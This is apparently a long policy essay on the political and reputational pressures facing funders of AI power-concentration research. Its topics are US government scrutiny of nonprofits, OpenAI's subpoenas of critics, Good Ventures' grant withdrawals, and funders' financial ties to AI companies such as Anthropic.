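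The Open Society Foundations were the first big funder to face pressure. On September 12, Trump said he wanted to look into Soros under the federal racketeering law. Later that month, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche directed prosecutors to investigate the network for a range of possible crimes, reportedly on White House orders (Callahan 2025, *Philanthropy in the Crosshairs*). The network called the accusations politically motivated. Vice President JD Vance had also threatened to go after a network of nonprofits that he accused of fomenting violence, and mentioned the Ford Foundation.

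Attorney General Pam Bondi gave more detailed orders in a memo on December 4, 2025. She told law enforcement to map the financial sponsors of what she called "Antifa-aligned extremists", and told prosecutors to consider tax crimes where extremist groups might have defrauded the IRS. Neither her memo nor Trump's took away any organization's tax exemption, as Pro Bono Partnership of Atlanta's *Recent Executive Actions Signalling a Shift in Scrutiny of Nonprofits* (2026) points out.

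The IRS's criminal division then became more involved. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal had reported a plan to install Trump allies there and reduce lawyers' role in its investigations. Fox Rothschild's *IRS Criminal Investigation Unit to Target Tax-Exempt Entities and Political Donors* (2025), a law firm's commentary on that report, questioned whether the unit could carry out the plan. CBS News later reported that IRS agents would join a command center at the FBI to investigate nonprofits, and an IRS spokesperson confirmed the two agencies were working together. In April 2026 the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told senators that 15 IRS employees were at the Justice Department for this purpose, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Moves Workers to DOJ for Domestic Terrorism Task Force* (2026).

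On August 27, 2026, the New York Post reported that aides close to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were drafting a "blueprint" for revoking tax exemptions. Its three unnamed sources mentioned the Open Society Foundations, the SPLC and the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR). Officials reportedly wanted to finish much of the crackdown before the midterm elections. Protect Democracy, a legal nonprofit, had already sued the Treasury and the IRS over what it considered the use of tax law against political opponents.

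Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock, both Democrats, responded with a letter on September 2 (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They asked for the blueprint, the names of its drafters and the criteria for choosing organizations by September 15. House Democrats had already sent the IRS sixteen questions, and in a follow-up letter that month they complained that it hadn't answered any of them (Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett, 2026).

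On November 17, 2026, the New York Times reported that the IRS had begun at least four criminal investigations as part of the crackdown, according to an internal agency memo. The pages the Times saw didn't identify the targets, and the status of the cases is unknown (quoted in Political Wire, *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups*, 2026). The memo also covered protests outside Delaney Hall, an immigration jail in Newark. IRS officials had looked at protesters' financial information, including their Venmo payments, and at groups the administration suspected of funding them, according to Walker's *The IRS has launched at least 4 criminal probes into left-wing groups* (2026). Officials had also used facial recognition to help identify some of the demonstrators. People who fund efforts to restrict AI surveillance may therefore have to worry about it being used against them.

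| Date | Government action | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Trump tells agencies to investigate funders of political violence | Ordered |
| September 2025 | Blanche tells prosecutors to investigate the Open Society Foundations | Ordered; the White House's role is only reported |
| October 2025 | Plan to put Trump allies in the IRS's criminal division | Reported |
| December 2025 | Bondi tells investigators to map the funders of "Antifa-aligned" groups | Ordered |
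| April 2026 | IRS employees work with the Justice Department on domestic terrorism | Carried out |
| April 2026 | The Justice Department indicts the SPLC | Carried out; case pending |
| August 2026 | Treasury plan to revoke exemptions | Reported |
| By November 2026 | IRS opens at least four criminal investigations | Carried out, according to an internal memo; targets unknown |

None of these accounts describes an exemption that the IRS revoked. Thomson Reuters' *Inside Tax-Exempt Status Audits, Revocation Challenges* reports about 1.9 million recognized exempt organizations, and IRS audits of such groups fell 34 percent in 2024 to a new low. The average charity is in very little danger. But the average is a poor guide to the risk for a funder of work on abuses by the federal government, because investigators may choose targets for their politics.

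Courts offer real but slow protection, and even a charity that wins has to pay for lawyers in the meantime. *Judges and Grand Juries Reject Trump's Efforts to Investigate* (Schulkin, Goodman and Khan, 2026) collects cases in which courts and grand juries rejected the administration's subpoenas, search warrants and indictments. But in August 2026 an Alabama judge refused to dismiss the charges against the SPLC as vindictive, finding that the group hadn't shown the necessary animus (Law360, *SPLC Bid To Get Charges Tossed As Vindictive Falls Short*).

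Two proposed changes could raise the risk. A House bill, H.R. 6800, would let the government end the tax exemption of a group that gives material support to a "terrorist supporting organization". The bill was in committee in January 2026, and an earlier version passed the House but stalled in the Senate, according to The NonProfit Times' *Threats And Bluster*. The Treasury is also planning new reporting rules, some of which concern fiscal sponsors. The administration says it wants more transparency, while advocates fear for the sponsored projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy* (2026). Young AI projects often rely on fiscal sponsors, so the rules would affect them early.

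### What section 7217 forbids

Since 1998, section 7217 of the federal tax code has barred senior officials from asking the IRS, "directly or indirectly", to start or stop an audit or other investigation of a particular taxpayer's tax liability. The ban covers the president, the vice president, the staff of their offices and cabinet members other than the attorney general. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

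The exceptions are narrow. For example, an official may forward a taxpayer's own written request, and the Treasury secretary may make a written request that follows from a change in tax policy. Wyden and Warnock asked Bessent whether he had made any request that he thought the second exception covered and, if so, which policy change had led to it.

NSPM-7 probably doesn't break this law, because Trump used it to tell the IRS to look for a type of conduct and named no taxpayer. The legality of the reported Treasury plan is more doubtful, since the plan allegedly concerned named organizations. If Bessent asked the IRS to audit the Open Society Foundations, he would break the law unless an exception applied. The statute doesn't list his aides, but the word "indirectly" would cover a request he made through them. Treasury staff could discuss general criteria for revoking exemptions without breaking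 the law.

The attorney general and members of Congress can still ask for an investigation. The ban also doesn't clearly cover investigations into terrorism or money laundering, because they aren't about tax liability. The charity can't enforce the law itself, because only the government can prosecute a violation. The Justice Department, which would have to charge the president's officials, answers to the president.

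Bisignano has denied that politics influences the agency. According to Wyden and Warnock, he testified in 2026 that the IRS had "never" acted on Trump's statements about his critics. In a letter, House Democrats also reminded him of a "100 percent" commitment not to open politically motivated cases (Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett, 2026). The four criminal investigations don't prove him wrong, since the unnamed targets may have committed tax crimes. But donors can't check whether they did, and have to decide whether to give before the facts come out.

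### Pressure on critics of AI projects and companies

On September 23, 2026, two House Republicans, Jason Smith of the Ways and Means Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, asked the IRS to examine nonprofits that oppose data centers. They alleged that groups linked to the Chinese Communist Party were "peddling disinformation campaigns against U.S. data center construction", according to ICNL's *Letter to IRS to investigate and revoke tax exempt status*, an entry in a database of congressional investigations. They cited reports by OpenAI and the Bitcoin Policy Institute as evidence of Chinese interference in the debate.

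The letter extended an existing campaign. In the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations* (2026), published in April, the same two chairmen had asked the IRS to review exempt groups they said were part of Chinese influence operations. According to NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*, Smith also told reporters that his committee had traced Chinese money to groups organizing the protests. He argued that China wants to win the race for computing power and that taxpayers shouldn't subsidize organizations that help it.

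Much of the concern is about Neville Roy Singham, a Shanghai-based technology entrepreneur who has funded socialist groups in the United States. Fox News reported in June 2026 that a Manhattan grand jury had issued subpoenas over alleged financial crimes connected with his giving. Fox News had earlier traced $285 million from him to a philanthropic fund and two shell corporations, which passed the money on to activist groups and media (Nomani, 2026, *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding*).

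Officials have good reason to investigate a charity if a foreign government secretly directs its campaign. Opposition to data centers is not in itself a reason, since residents can object to noise or higher electricity bills without any help from China. Funders of work on AI and concentrated power have a different cause from the data-center protesters, so the letter matters to them mainly as a precedent. It shows that criticism of the AI industry can lead to a request for an IRS investigation if the critic has foreign ties. Some of these funders, such as the Estonian Jaan Tallinn, are foreign, and a hostile legislator could make even their lawful gifts sound sinister.

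Companies can impose similar burdens through private lawsuits. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits as part of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who opposed the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. The recipients included the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, and The Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had criticized the restructuring. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, a three-person policy group that had advocated for SB 53, California's AI safety law. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy served the subpoena at his home while he was having dinner with his wife, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

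Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's reasons in October 2025. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that it is routine for a company to seek evidence from an outsider who joins a case. He also said several groups had begun campaigning against the restructuring after Musk sued, so OpenAI wanted to know who funded them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin replied that Musk didn't fund Encode.

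OpenAI's explanation is plausible for questions about Musk's money but less convincing as a reason to ask for an advocate's messages about a state bill. Whatever the company intended, the subpoenas burdened very small organizations. The Midas Project's founder said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of its subpoena. Such subpoenas can also worry donors more than grantees, because OpenAI asked who funded the groups' work. A company could learn the identity of a donor who wanted to restrain it and had given privately to avoid attention.

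### The argument that scrutiny is legitimate

Tax exemption is a public subsidy with conditions, so someone has to check whether charities meet them, and not every inquiry is politically motivated. Under pressure from both parties, the IRS opened audits of more than three dozen tax-exempt hospitals in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Scrutiny of Tax-Exempt Status Leaves Democrats Skittish*. Washington State sued Providence, a Catholic hospital system, over its treatment of poor patients and obtained $150 million in refunds and debt relief.

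The law also supports part of the administration's position on illegal activity. In 1975 the IRS ruled that an antiwar organization couldn't be tax-exempt because its main activity was holding protests where it urged people to break local laws. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's decision to revoke Bob Jones University's exemption over its racial discrimination. A charity that paid people to block the entrance of an AI company's offices could therefore have a legal problem, even if the protest were peaceful, whereas publishing a study of the company would not create one.

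In September 2024, before Trump returned to office, Smith's House Ways and Means Committee sent the IRS seven letters asking it to investigate tax-exempt groups (*Chairman Smith Calls on IRS to Crack Down on Tax-Exempt Groups*, 2025). Smith argued that some of these groups had links to foreign terrorist organizations or had helped spread antisemitism on campuses. If a group does finance terrorism, its politics shouldn't protect it.

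Conservatives have their own reasons to distrust the IRS. In 2013 the Treasury's inspector general found that the agency had picked out applications for tax exemption by looking for names such as "Tea Party" and "Patriots". Of 296 applications set aside for possible political activity, 160 were still open in December 2012, some after more than three years. The IRS had also asked applicants unnecessary questions about their donors. A later report found that it had also picked out applications using words associated with the left, such as "Progressive" and "Occupy". In 2017 the government apologized to some of the conservative groups and settled a lawsuit with others.

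The IRS's treatment of Tea Party groups is a close parallel to the present fears, because the agency harmed them mostly through delay and paperwork. A group that waited two years for a decision on its tax status lost an election cycle even if the IRS approved it. Conservative donors also feared exposure. In 2021 the Supreme Court sided with the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group founded by the Koch brothers, and struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors.

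Some conservatives therefore worry about what a Democratic president would do with the present administration's methods. They include Lawson Bader, who runs the conservative donor-advised fund DonorsTrust, according to Callahan. Republican efforts to expose donors could also affect Freedom 250, a Trump-linked group that spent tens of millions of undisclosed dollars on the country's birthday, CBS News' *Republicans spent years targeting progressive dark money* reported. Fear that Democrats will later use the same methods may restrain the administration more than section 7217 does.

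Proper enforcement differs from retaliation in how the government chooses its targets. Evidence of a crime or of spending outside a charity's purposes is a good reason for an audit, but an opinion about capitalism is not. Officials who want to show that they apply the rules evenly could publish their criteria, as Wyden and Warnock asked.

### How funders have responded

The best-documented change in giving has come from donor-advised fund sponsors. ProPublica identified 22 nonprofits, each raising at least $1 million a year, that Fidelity Charitable had once paid but no longer listed. They included pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian groups as well as the conservative Epoch Times. Seven replied to ProPublica's questions, and four of those said they had received no explanation or an unclear one. ProPublica found no evidence that the sponsors chose by viewpoint, but some of their decisions were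 inconsistent. Both Fidelity Charitable and Schwab's fund still listed at least 20 universities under federal investigation. Schwab's fund also kept sending money to the VDARE Foundation, which ran a white nationalist website, while New York's attorney general was investigating it.

These sponsors differ from typical funders because they handle other people's money, belong to networks of financial firms, and gain nothing from a controversial grant. Their behavior shows how an institution acts when it bears some of the risk and has no stake in the cause. Members of Congress, mostly Republicans, have opened more than 135 investigations into nonprofits since 2025, so a sponsor that always stopped payments at the first inquiry would have to drop many charities.

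Foundations with causes of their own have reacted in different ways. Callahan wrote in November 2025 that many had carried on with only minor changes to their priorities, and that some leaders hoped to wait out Trump's term. His sources would speak frankly only if he didn't name them, which is a sign of caution. But he relied on interviews rather than a survey, and doesn't say how many foundations fell into each group. His account also can't separate the effects of fear from those of habit, since he blames the sector's passivity largely on complacency and a preference for neutral expertise, both much older than NSPM-7.

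Callahan names the Freedom Together Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Marguerite Casey Foundation among the funders that increased their grants and urged their peers to do the same. Marguerite Casey planned to give away $130 million in 2025, compared with about $23 million in a normal year. It decided this months before NSPM-7, so it was responding to Trump's wider policies rather than to a specific threat of prosecution. After the fund sponsors cut off the SPLC, a group of major donors and foundations publicly asked them to reverse the decision (Democracy Alliance, *Major Donors, Donor Networks and Foundations Call on Fidelity, Vanguard*). Sixteen Democratic state attorneys general also objected.

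Funders of AI work didn't retreat from public view either. MacArthur and Ford joined Humanity AI's $500 million pledge in October 2025, weeks after Vance mentioned Ford in his threat. In 2026 Longview Philanthropy invited proposals on extreme power concentration, including the oversight of government AI. Both examples suggest that fear hasn't kept philanthropy away from the subject. They are weaker evidence about the boldest projects, because a funder can announce a broad program and still decline a project that accuses the president of wrongdoing.

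Changes in wording and anonymity are harder to detect. A foundation that would once have described a grant as resisting authoritarianism might now describe the same work as government accountability. Donors can stay anonymous by using a donor-advised fund or one of Longview's private funds, but people also do this out of modesty or to avoid requests for money. A rise in anonymous giving would therefore be poor evidence of fear unless it was concentrated in subjects the administration dislikes.

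The midterm results will change some of these risks. When Democrats take over the House in January 2027, Smith and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships and the subpoena power that comes with them. But the IRS and the Justice Department will remain under Trump until January 2029, and a foundation that makes a three-year grant today has to plan for that whole period.

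## How a large donor's concern for reputation reaches grant decisions

A donor who relies on a grant adviser seldom has to refuse a proposal. Once the adviser's staff know what she doesn't want her name attached to, they stop proposing it, and after a while people stop applying for it. The best-documented example is Good Ventures and its adviser Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In 2024 the donor, Dustin Moskovitz, and the adviser's staff argued with critics on a public forum about how his concerns affected grants, in more detail than donors usually give.

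### How a preference reaches applicants

Suppose twenty groups a year ask a donor's adviser to fund politically sensitive work on AI. The adviser investigates ten and recommends five, and the donor pays for all five. The donor then says she would rather not be associated with this kind of work. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the effect of her remark could spread.

| | Before | First year after | Third year after |
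|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that ask for money | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Groups the adviser investigates | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Grants the adviser recommends | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Grants the donor refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grants the donor pays for | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the third year the donor refuses nothing, yet five groups go without money they would once have received. The adviser's files don't show the loss either. They contain four requests, which may be weak because the ablest founders have found other donors or careers. Someone who read the files could sincerely conclude that the field lacks good proposals. The files would look the same if that were true and the donor had no objection, so an outsider can't use a list of rejected grants to distinguish the two cases.

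The staff who recommend grants can also be more cautious than the donor. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (Aceso Under Glass, 2025), Oliver Habryka argued that Open Philanthropy could recommend a project only if it was *obviously* harmless to Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, and is an interested party because Lightcone had lost its Good Ventures funding. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own but sent a written reply.

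Staff can consider reputation when assessing a grant, before any donor sees the assessment. In *Day in the Life*, Yang (2026) describes her work as a communications officer at Coefficient Giving, where her team advises grantmakers on the risks of potential grants. The team has more than doubled in two years, to seven people. On the day she describes, her manager asks for her view of a Washington grantee's work. She doesn't say whether the team's advice has ever stopped a grant. Communications staff probably advise grantmakers at many other large foundations too.

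### Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, enter no new causes in the near term. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants and less than 10 percent of any one program. Good Ventures said its leaders had too little time and energy to engage with so many subjects. It also said that Open Philanthropy's staff hadn't made the decision and that the decision did not reflect on the grantees' work. Good Ventures acknowledged that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

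The announcement didn't name the areas. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers (Berger, 2024, *An update from Good Ventures*). Readers there pieced together a list that included wild animals, insects and other invertebrates, and "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. Habryka added LessWrong's wider community to the list and complained that Good Ventures was blacklisting methods and associations rather than choosing fewer priorities. Moskovitz partly agreed, replying that "broad strokes" had been necessary.

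Work on power concentration wasn't on the readers' list, so the episode is evidence of how a donor's preferences take effect but not of a decision against that field. It also shows how much a small withdrawal can matter. Habryka put Good Ventures' grants at about $600 million a year. Five percent of that is $30 million, more than seven times the size of the only public funding round on power concentration that 80,000 Hours knew of in 2025.

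### Moskovitz's stated reasons

Moskovitz objected to the term "PR risk" as too narrow. In the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, he listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as resources he had less of than money. Every cause used some of them, and he most resented using them on causes he wasn't convinced by. For example, he had thought for a long time about funding insect welfare instead of more work on chickens, cows and pigs, and still wasn't persuaded.

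Moskovitz would accept such burdens for work he believed in, and gave the example of his "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work" in that election year. He had taken on that political risk deliberately and had less patience left for risks that grantees might create for him.

He also felt responsible for what his money did, and didn't want to find out that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. At first he tried to handle this grant by grant, but he couldn't predict which grants would lead to results he disliked, so he stopped funding whole areas. He wrote that he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either. Cari Tuna has described the relationship more warmly, telling Stanford PACS that the couple manage uncertainty by investing in expert grantmakers and trusting them, because they are closest to the work. Her examples came from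 scientific research, where a failed grant rarely embarrasses anyone.

One of Moskovitz's examples involved Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. In 2019 the couple's philanthropy made a grant to a group that later supported Boudin. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but people in the city still held it against the couple, and a public clarification helped only a little. Moskovitz had once suggested giving money to an independent organization that would choose its own grants and take responsibility for them. His team told him that critics wouldn't accept the distinction, and he thought they were right.

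People still disagree about how to read these posts. In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one reader argued that "concern for his reputation" leaves out Moskovitz's sense of moral responsibility. Habryka answered that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings while confirming the broad picture. The motive matters to applicants because a donor who fears bad press might still pay for a controversial project anonymously, while one who feels responsible for the result would refuse even if nobody could find out.

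Relying on Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, Moskovitz accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it.

### The dispute over right-of-center AI policy

In November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, wanted to correct what he saw as misconceptions about its grants. Posting as lukeprog (2024) in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he wrote that most people in AI policy lean left, which made work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected". He said his team regularly recommended such work "to several funders". A reader called Jason noticed that he hadn't mentioned Good Ventures there and asked whether that meant anything.

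Five days later Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, but didn't exclude everything even slightly right of center. He added that Good Ventures funded plenty of work involving Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships, which place technology experts in policy jobs. Funding such work is different from paying a conservative organization to make conservative arguments, which some Republicans may find more persuasive. Another reader asked which kinds of advocacy he meant and got no answer.

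Muehlhauser didn't think the refusals should change anyone's plans. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other donors, and he estimated that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-center work on catastrophic risks from AI. He thought the bottleneck was a shortage of good proposals. His team had searched for years and found only a few that met its standard.

Habryka thought this greatly understated Good Ventures' importance. He estimated that it supplied about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and argued that its refusals gave founders a strong reason not to work with the political right. Muehlhauser replied that the figure was wrong, "including specifically for my team", but did not give another. Habryka then proposed a bet that the true share for 2024 was above 90 percent, not counting grants that other donors would have made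 anyway. He calculated that even a 5 percent share for other donors would have required about three new projects a year on the scale of one recent fund, from which he credited Open Philanthropy with about $10 million a year. His estimate is weakest for AI governance and policy, the subject in dispute, because he conceded that he knew less about that area and that Good Ventures' share there could be substantially lower.

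The two also drew different conclusions from the fact that the other donors declined most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. To Habryka this meant that a project Good Ventures refused would probably go unfunded. But one project can go to several donors. If five donors each accept a fifth of what they see, and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them says yes is

$$1-(1-0.2)^5 \approx 0.67.$$

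Donors with similar political worries would tend to refuse the same projects, so a project that one of them turns down is less likely to be funded by another. Habryka wrote that he wouldn't be very surprised if 60 percent of the grants referred to other donors went ahead.

His better argument concerns proposals that never reach an adviser. He suspected that Muehlhauser didn't meet most of the people who could do good right-of-center work, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Muehlhauser asked him to send them to the open call for applications. Both could be right, since good proposals may have been scarce in 2024 because founders expected a refusal. The timing partly supports Muehlhauser. Habryka dates Moskovitz's growing concern for his reputation to mid-2023 or early 2024, and if good proposals were already rare before then, the change can't have caused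 the original shortage. But Muehlhauser said only that Good Ventures had stated its preference "some time ago", which could mean before or after the search began.

Good Ventures has since loosened the restriction. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy added a note to *An update from Good Ventures* saying that the foundation would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case, and would again fund work on digital minds. Open Philanthropy didn't consider this a huge change in practice, since it was already sending more projects to other donors.

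### How much other donors now give

Published totals don't separate right-of-center AI policy from other work, but they show that Good Ventures' share of the money Coefficient Giving directs has fallen. That share was about 80 percent in 2025, when other donors' money more than doubled to over $200 million, so those donors must have given roughly $100 million or less in 2024. An encyclopedia article, *Coefficient Giving*, puts the 2024 total at over $650 million, which would make Good Ventures' share that year at least about 85 percent. Habryka's 95 percent is possible for 2024, but nothing public confirms it.

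For 2025 his figure would need a very large discount for grants that other donors would have made anyway. If Good Ventures gave $800 million, it could account for 95 percent of the giving that Coefficient influenced only if Coefficient's advice was responsible for no more than

$$800 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 42$$

million dollars of the other donors' $200 million. Four-fifths of their money would have had to go to the same grants without any advice.

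These totals include grants for malaria nets and housing policy. For AI safety alone, the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers, gives rough estimates of how much about a dozen funders give. By its estimates, Coefficient gave $400 million in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the group's total, and will give $1 billion in 2026, about 56 percent. Most of the other growth comes from Longview Philanthropy, at $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, at $250 million. The digest reached the Longview figure by simply doubling the increase in Longview's published total over the first half of the year. The estimate for Coefficient may be too high, because Berger wrote in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. If Coefficient's giving stayed at $400 million and the other estimates were right, its share would drop to about a third.

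So an applicant whom Good Ventures turns down has more places to go than in 2024. But in the same letter, Berger expected that working with more donors would bring a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation toward increased risk aversion". An adviser with thirty clients instead of one may feel safest with grants that none of them would mind. Habryka had raised a related worry in 2024, that a new donor who used Open Philanthropy couldn't be sure its staff had stopped protecting Moskovitz.

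Moskovitz's own position may have softened too. He had cut off funding to Habryka's organization two years before Habryka opened a new grant program in July 2026. The program's announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, tentatively listed about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round, though funders could still withdraw. Jaan Tallinn had offered $10 million if other donors matched it.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

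The most useful evidence would be a record of every inquiry Open Philanthropy received about right-of-center AI policy, including those that never became applications. For each one, the record would need to include what staff recommended, whether someone else eventually funded the idea, and how staff rated it before they considered what any donor would accept. Muehlhauser would be right about the proposals that existed if staff rated most of the ideas poorly, and wrong if they rated many highly and those projects failed for lack of money.

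Such a record would still miss founders who never inquired. Researchers could interview people who considered starting a conservative AI policy group and ask what stopped them, though some would blame a funder for a plan they had dropped for other reasons. The change in October 2025 offers a better test. If the refusals had been discouraging founders, strong right-of-center applications should have increased once the news spread, and faster than applications from nonpartisan groups, because AI policy was attracting more people and money overall. Only Coefficient has these figures, and it could publish yearly counts without naming any applicant.

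### Why power concentration is especially exposed

Research on power grabs, unlike research on whether an AI model hides its goals, can read as an accusation because it has to consider who might attempt one. A legal study of how a president could replace reluctant officials with AI has to examine the powers and orders of actual presidents, and readers will apply it to the one in office. A study of a takeover from inside an AI company has the same problem, because only a few companies could attempt it and their chief executives are famous. Researchers can avoid naming anyone by writing about "an actor with control of the executive branch", but an agency lawyer who wants to prevent an abuse needs to know which office, contract and statute they mean.

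All the problems Moskovitz described apply to such work, even if a donor doesn't object to the subject. She may have to defend a grantee's claims about a president to people who support him, and the government may retaliate. A group she funds today for careful research may back a particular politician in three years, much as the recipient of the 2019 grant later supported Boudin. Her ties to an AI company may give her another reason for caution.

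The dispute about right-of-center work also matters more here than in most of AI policy. Conservative lawyers who warned that a Republican president could misuse AI would be harder to dismiss as partisan, and a lasting law against AI surveillance will need Republican votes. A donor who avoids both conservative advocacy and work that sounds hostile to the president is left mostly with neutral research. Yet a conservative group might not benefit from Moskovitz's money, because opponents could point to his support for Democrats. Muehlhauser noted that some organizations have more impact when Good Ventures isn't their main funder, and this could easily be true of conservative groups.

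Neither Moskovitz nor Muehlhauser mentioned refusing a project on power concentration, so the claim that concern for reputation could block such projects is an inference from the reasons they gave. Some of what Muehlhauser wrote counts against that inference. He listed concentration of power among the AI risks his colleagues were weighing, said that leading AI companies were creating enormous risks, and thought that grantees criticized them too rarely. He also gave a reason unrelated to reputation for preferring research. His colleagues were unsure which AI risks were worst and what would reduce them, so they had put most of the money into training people and producing basic knowledge instead of advocacy for particular measures.

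### The right to refuse and the case for saying so

Few of the critics thought Moskovitz owed anyone a grant. Jason wrote that it is generally unfair to criticize donors for declining work that conflicts with their values. A commenter in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* did not object to Good Ventures refusing some right-wing projects, because he thought the ideas behind them were bad. There are also practical reasons to accept a donor's refusal. A reluctant donor is a poor backer for a controversial project, since she may withdraw at the first bad headline, after the group has hired staff. And if every refusal by a large donor brings months of public complaint, other rich people may stay out of the field.

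Jason objected that Good Ventures hadn't said what it would no longer fund. When one funder dominates a field, he argued, people need to know what it won't pay for so that they can adjust. Someone who cares about a subject that Good Ventures has ruled out might do more good by earning money to fund it than by looking for a job in it. Other donors need the information too, because Good Ventures hoped that they would take over some of what it was dropping. One donor on the forum asked whether Open Philanthropy's staff would list the grants they would otherwise have recommended, because he might fund some himself.

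Moskovitz said less because any further detail, he wrote, became "additional attack surface area". He was thinking mainly of critics within effective altruism, but for work on power concentration the danger would also come from officials. A foundation that announced it wouldn't fund criticism of the president would show him that intimidation works. A published list can also become outdated. Good Ventures loosened its limits on right-of-center work less than a year after Muehlhauser described them, and a founder who had read only the first statement might still not be seeking its funding.

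A donor could help applicants without disclosing her reasons. Her adviser could state that one of its donors has excluded a subject, that this is not a judgement on the quality of proposals, and that it will show good ones to other donors. Muehlhauser's posts came close to this, inviting groups that didn't suit Good Ventures to apply anyway and promising to refer the strong ones to other donors. But he confirmed the exclusion only after a reader noticed a missing name, and a founder still couldn't tell whether the exclusion covered her project.

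## Funders' ties to AI companies and governments

Some of the biggest funders of AI safety have owned shares in the companies that their grantees watch. They may also have relatives or former colleagues there, rely on gifts from the companies' employees, or support researchers who can't work without the companies' cooperation. Governments also have ties to the field because they fund research, host staff whose salaries charities pay, and choose which experts to consult. Any of these ties could make a funder or grantee reluctant to treat a particular company or government as one that might seize power. Journalists have documented the ties well but have found little direct evidence that a tie changed a grant.

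### Anthropic's public offering and the money it may release

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each, and nearly all the proceeds, about $79 billion before fees, went to the company (Anthropic, 2026). The offering valued Anthropic at a record $1.5 trillion, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). At the offering price, the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their equity was worth $112 billion, about three times its value in February. The pledge is voluntary and can be revoked, according to the headline of Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026).

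Employees have less freedom for now. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that they could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day, but many can't sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027. Anthropic matches employees' gifts at up to three to one, so a gift of $10,000 could bring a charity $40,000. The company has also put about 5 percent of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into its own Public Benefit Fund.

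The founders keep control of Anthropic even if they honor the pledge in full. A holding company owned by the seven founders has a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A founder keeps a say in that vote even after giving away 98 percent of her stock. Together the seven own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, so after giving away 80 percent of their stock they would own about 2 percent and still have a majority of the votes. The main check on them is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. The special share also lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

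So the founders would give away wealth under the pledge but keep their power over a company that could help someone concentrate power to an extreme degree. The pledge might even add to their influence, since they would presumably have a large say in where the $112 billion went.

In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said AI wealth could bring about $40 billion a year in new giving. The estimate comes from an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at about $370 billion and assumed they would spend a tenth of that each year.

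Both inputs are shaky, as Berger himself said in a July 2026 debate with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich. Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient funds, published the debate as *What should we do about all this AI money?* Reich thought the total could be far too high, because wealthy donors have tended to give only 1 or 1.5 percent a year. On assets of $400 billion, the round figure Berger used in the debate, that would be $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Reich blamed donor-advised funds in particular, since they have no minimum payout. Berger believed they pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Reich replied that, even with that average, some accounts can go untouched for a lifetime.

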